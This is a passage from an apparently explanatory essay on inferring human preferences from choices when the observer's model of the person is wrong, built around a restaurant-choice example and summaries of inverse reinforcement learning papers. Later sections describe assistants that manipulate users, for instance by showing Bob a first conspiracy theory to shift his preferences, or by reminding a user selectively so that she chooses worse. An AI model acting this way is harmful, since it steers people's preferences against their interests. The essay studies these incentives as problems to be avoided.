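Here $\theta^*$ stands for the person's true preferences and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. The right-hand side measures how far her real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the model's $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant $c$ is larger when choices depend more sharply on preferences. Halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred preferences.

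The bound requires that if valuing chocolate more makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, valuing it still more doesn't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Memory could violate this condition. Suppose the bad evening lowers the woman's estimate by 4 points when she recalls it. She recalls it 10% of the time if she prefers Thai food by 1 point or less, but 50% of the time if she prefers it by 2 points, because the evening then stands out more. She books Italian 55% of the time if she is indifferent, 34% if she prefers Thai by 1 point, and 50% if she prefers it by 2.

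Hong and colleagues also tested simulated people who misjudged their surroundings, were short-sighted or were still learning. They then collected data from ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. As the model came closer to the players' behaviour, the inferred reward became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the analysis treated all ten players as one.

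*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors the Boltzmann rule tolerates. An observer using the rule will identify the best course of action as long as people choose the truly best option more often than any other, and choose every option sometimes. Suppose the woman prefers Thai food by 2 points and a memory lowers her estimate by 1.5. She books Thai 62% of the time, and an observer that ignores memory correctly infers that she prefers it. If the memory lowers her estimate by 4 points, as in the earlier examples, the observer wrongly infers that she prefers the alternative.

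Even in the milder case, the observer thinks she prefers Thai by only 0.5 points. If the Thai restaurant moves and the longer walk lowers its value to her by 1 point, the observer will wrongly send her to the Italian one. Skalse and Abate showed that a correct ranking of every possible plan is guaranteed only if people follow the Boltzmann rule itself, although the observer may be wrong about $\beta$.

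*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticised the way Hong and colleagues measured error. A preference of 0.02 points for Thai food is numerically close to one of 0.02 points for Italian, but the two rank the restaurants in opposite orders. The paper also objected that Hong and colleagues assumed a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that they didn't establish how often the regularity condition holds.

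Skalse and Abate instead compared how reward functions rank plans. By this measure, no model in which choices vary smoothly with preferences is safe from small errors in the observed choice probabilities. The woman would book Thai 50.5% of the time with the first of those preferences and 49.5% with the second, so an error of one percentage point could reverse the ranking. The reversal would matter little, since booking the wrong restaurant would leave her only 0.02 points worse off.

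Their result about discount rates is harder to dismiss. Suppose the observer thinks she discounts each week by a factor of 0.91, when the true factor is 0.9. The observer could then add a gain of 1,000 points this week and a loss of 1,099 next week to the rewards it infers for her without changing its predictions, because at 0.91 the two cancel out. At 0.9, together they are worth about 11 points, which far outweighs her preference for Thai food. An observer could exclude such strange reward functions in advance, but Skalse and Abate warn that it might exclude the true one too.

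*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent and more favourable result for the observer. If some reward function close to the true one explains an expert's behaviour, the error in the model adds only the expert's own shortfall. That shortfall is small if the person chooses well. But a woman who likes Thai food and avoids it loses almost 1.8 points every Friday, and the reward function that explains her bookings isn't close to her real preferences.

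*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning from comparisons when part of the situation is hidden. Errors about the hidden part add a term to the reward error that is separate from the error due to having few comparisons. If the same holds when the hidden part is a memory, collecting more bookings would not remove that term.

### A driver who overlooks the ice

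Sometimes a wrong model can't even reproduce the behaviour. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention. Before setting off, the driver chooses which objects to keep in mind, with a bias towards noticing traffic cones and ignoring ice. The driver then plans as if nothing else were there. But the car slips sideways 40% of the time on ice and may hit a cone or a parked car.

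Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 drives and fitted a standard model, which assumes that the driver notices everything. They gave the model the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discount rate. No fitted reward captured the behaviour. The best-fitting version drove erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. It also mostly used one of the two ice patches, although the original driver had visited both about equally often. However, they chose this scenario to demonstrate the failure, and another kind of reward function might have fitted better.

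A memory limit could have the same effect, but this is an inference, because the experiment was only about attention. Suppose the woman likes Thai food by 2 points, and each month there is an equal chance that the bad evening comes to mind at the start and stays there, or doesn't come to mind at all. She books Italian 88% of the time in months when she remembers it and 12% in the others, which averages to half the time. An observer that gives each restaurant a fixed value can match that average, but it then predicts four Italian bookings in a row in only 6% of four-week months, when the true figure is 30%.

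A poor fit of this kind would at least show the observer that something is missing, but there would be no such sign if the bad evening were on her mind all year.

### What to do about it

One response is to build a richer model of the person. Hong and colleagues' average-case result and the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) both support this. In the simulations, treating every biased person as a Boltzmann chooser harmed the inferences much more than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice, and the observer concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more. Banerjee and colleagues also used about 12 minutes of driving to infer what simulated drivers tended to overlook, though they already knew the drivers' rewards.

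A richer model has more unknowns, so more sets of preferences can fit the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that attempts to learn the model from data have run into serious practical problems. An assistant's correct estimate of how someone makes decisions can also become wrong as that person learns, as *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows.

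Another response is to keep every plausible explanation and act cautiously. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option with the best worst-case result across the reward functions that fit the evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the woman prefers Thai food to Italian by 2 points and a 70% chance that she prefers Italian by 2. A nearby food hall is worth 1 point less to her than her favourite, whichever that is. The assistant can also ask what she remembers about the Thai restaurant. As before, she describes the bad evening 80% of the time if it has been on her mind and 20% of the time if it hasn't.

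| What the assistant does | Average loss if she likes Thai food | Average loss if she prefers Italian | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books Italian | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Books Thai | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Books the food hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks, then books Thai only if she describes the bad evening | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the system does not ask her a question, the cautious choice is the food hall, which guarantees her a mediocre birthday. Caution also requires bounds on the candidate reward functions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without such bounds, every plan has an arbitrarily bad result under some candidate, so the worst case gives no reason to choose one plan over another.

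Asking her does better than the food hall in both cases, if the two explanations are the only ones and her answers are as informative as assumed. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes collecting people's reasons along with their preferences, which would suit this problem. "Italian, because the curry was cold last time" is much more useful than "Italian". But she may not know her reasons, and frequent questions would annoy her.

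*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways of influencing people, including training, so that their answers fit the model the system already uses. This could make the answers easier to interpret, but it changes the person to suit the system.

The observer could also predict what she will do and make no claim about what she wants. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) predicts behaviour first and infers rewards afterwards. If people don't choose as the method assumes, the second stage still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs. An observer that stopped after the first stage would avoid that mistake. Banerjee and colleagues note that imitation works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble old ones.

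Predicting her choices is enough for an ordinary Friday in her old neighbourhood but not in a new city. An assistant that books whatever she would have booked also repeats her mistakes. For the birthday dinner, asking her seems best, because the right restaurant depends on which explanation is true and one question takes little time.

### When the assistant changes what she remembers

So far the observer's errors haven't affected the woman's memories. But an assistant that makes bookings, shows photographs or sends reminders affects what she will remember the next time she chooses.

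Suppose she liked the two restaurants equally, and every Friday the assistant showed her a photograph from a good Italian dinner. If the photograph raised her estimate of the Italian restaurant by 1 point, she would book it 73% of the time. An assistant that ignored the effect of the photographs would infer that she preferred the Italian restaurant by 1 point, and might show her more photographs of Italian dinners. It could avoid this by including the photographs in her history when it applies the joint model, but it would need to know how strongly they affect her and for how long.

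Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such situations more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's evaluations depend on her cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges things, so it also covers memories. The assistant's actions can change this state. Its influence is the difference between how the state develops with the assistant and how it would have developed if the assistant had always done nothing.

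In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Seeing the first one is worth −100 to him, but it makes him value each further one at +100. If the assistant maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each step over three or more steps, its best plan is to change his preferences by showing him the first one.

Making the assistant more short-sighted would remove this incentive but could create others. For example, clickbait attracts clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that an assistant could have and found a weakness in each.

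| What the assistant aims for | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Her satisfaction at each moment, as she judges it then | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| The best outcome as she judges it at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| The best outcome as she judged it at the start | Her early preferences can become locked in |
| The best outcome by the preferences she would have developed without the assistant | The assistant can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her |
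| Her satisfaction at each moment, without changing how her preferences develop | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her satisfaction at the next step only | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| The best outcome by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change her |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could have | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

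The last goal could rule out a helpful reminder, even though it looks the safest. Suppose the woman would enjoy Thai food more, and a reminder of her good dinners would lead her to book it. While the bad evening is on her mind, she expects the Thai meal to be worse, so she would object to the plan in one of her possible cognitive states. Her objection comes from a mistaken forecast, but a model that combines beliefs and preferences in one state can't distinguish it from a difference in taste. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Changing the story in one of their examples can make the same influence seem desirable, even though the mathematics stays the same.

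### Telling a helpful reminder from steering

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) represent beliefs and preferences separately. They argue that AI systems inevitably affect how people's preferences form, so designers have to govern that influence as well as satisfy the resulting preferences. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment shows that choosing what people see can affect them on a large scale, though it isn't evidence of lasting changes in preference. Kanwal and Tran add that even asking about a preference can change it.

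They propose five constraints, which could be used to test whether a reminder is helpful. The reminder shouldn't increase conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values. She should endorse the result afterwards. The reminder shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have changed without it. It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. And when the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

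The test of later endorsement has the same weakness as judging everything at the end, since Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses what happened to him. The limit on influence depends on what counts as "otherwise" and on how the assistant measures change. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing choices when preferences aren't visible. By that measure, one accurate reminder that moved the woman from booking Italian 88% of the time to booking Thai 88% of the time would look like a drastic change of preference. A photograph that nudged her a little each week could stay within the weekly limit, and only a strict limit on the total change would rule it out.

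True reminders can also mislead, although accuracy seems the most promising test for memories. In the earlier example of selective memory, good dinners came to mind a fifth as easily as bad ones, so the woman believed that about 55% of Thai dinners were good, when 86% were. If the assistant reminds her only of good dinners until they come to mind five times as easily as bad ones, she will believe that 97% are good. Her error will fall from 31 percentage points to 11, so the reminders will pass the accuracy test if the assistant compares only her beliefs before and after.

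Yet her choice may have become worse. Thai dinners are still worth 7.1 on average, but she now expects 7.8. If Italian dinners are reliably worth 7.5, Italian is the better choice. She booked it before the reminders, though for the wrong reason, and now she books Thai.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure any of this, including the size of the limits, the baseline for comparison and the standard of accuracy. They also accept that the absence of intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

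One safeguard would be for the assistant to draw reminders at random from all seven dinners and tell her why they appear. Frequent reminders would then move her belief towards 86% but not beyond it. However, one in seven would be about the cold curry, and she may prefer not to think about that evening. If she asks the assistant to stop, it should, even though her tastes will then be harder to infer from her bookings.
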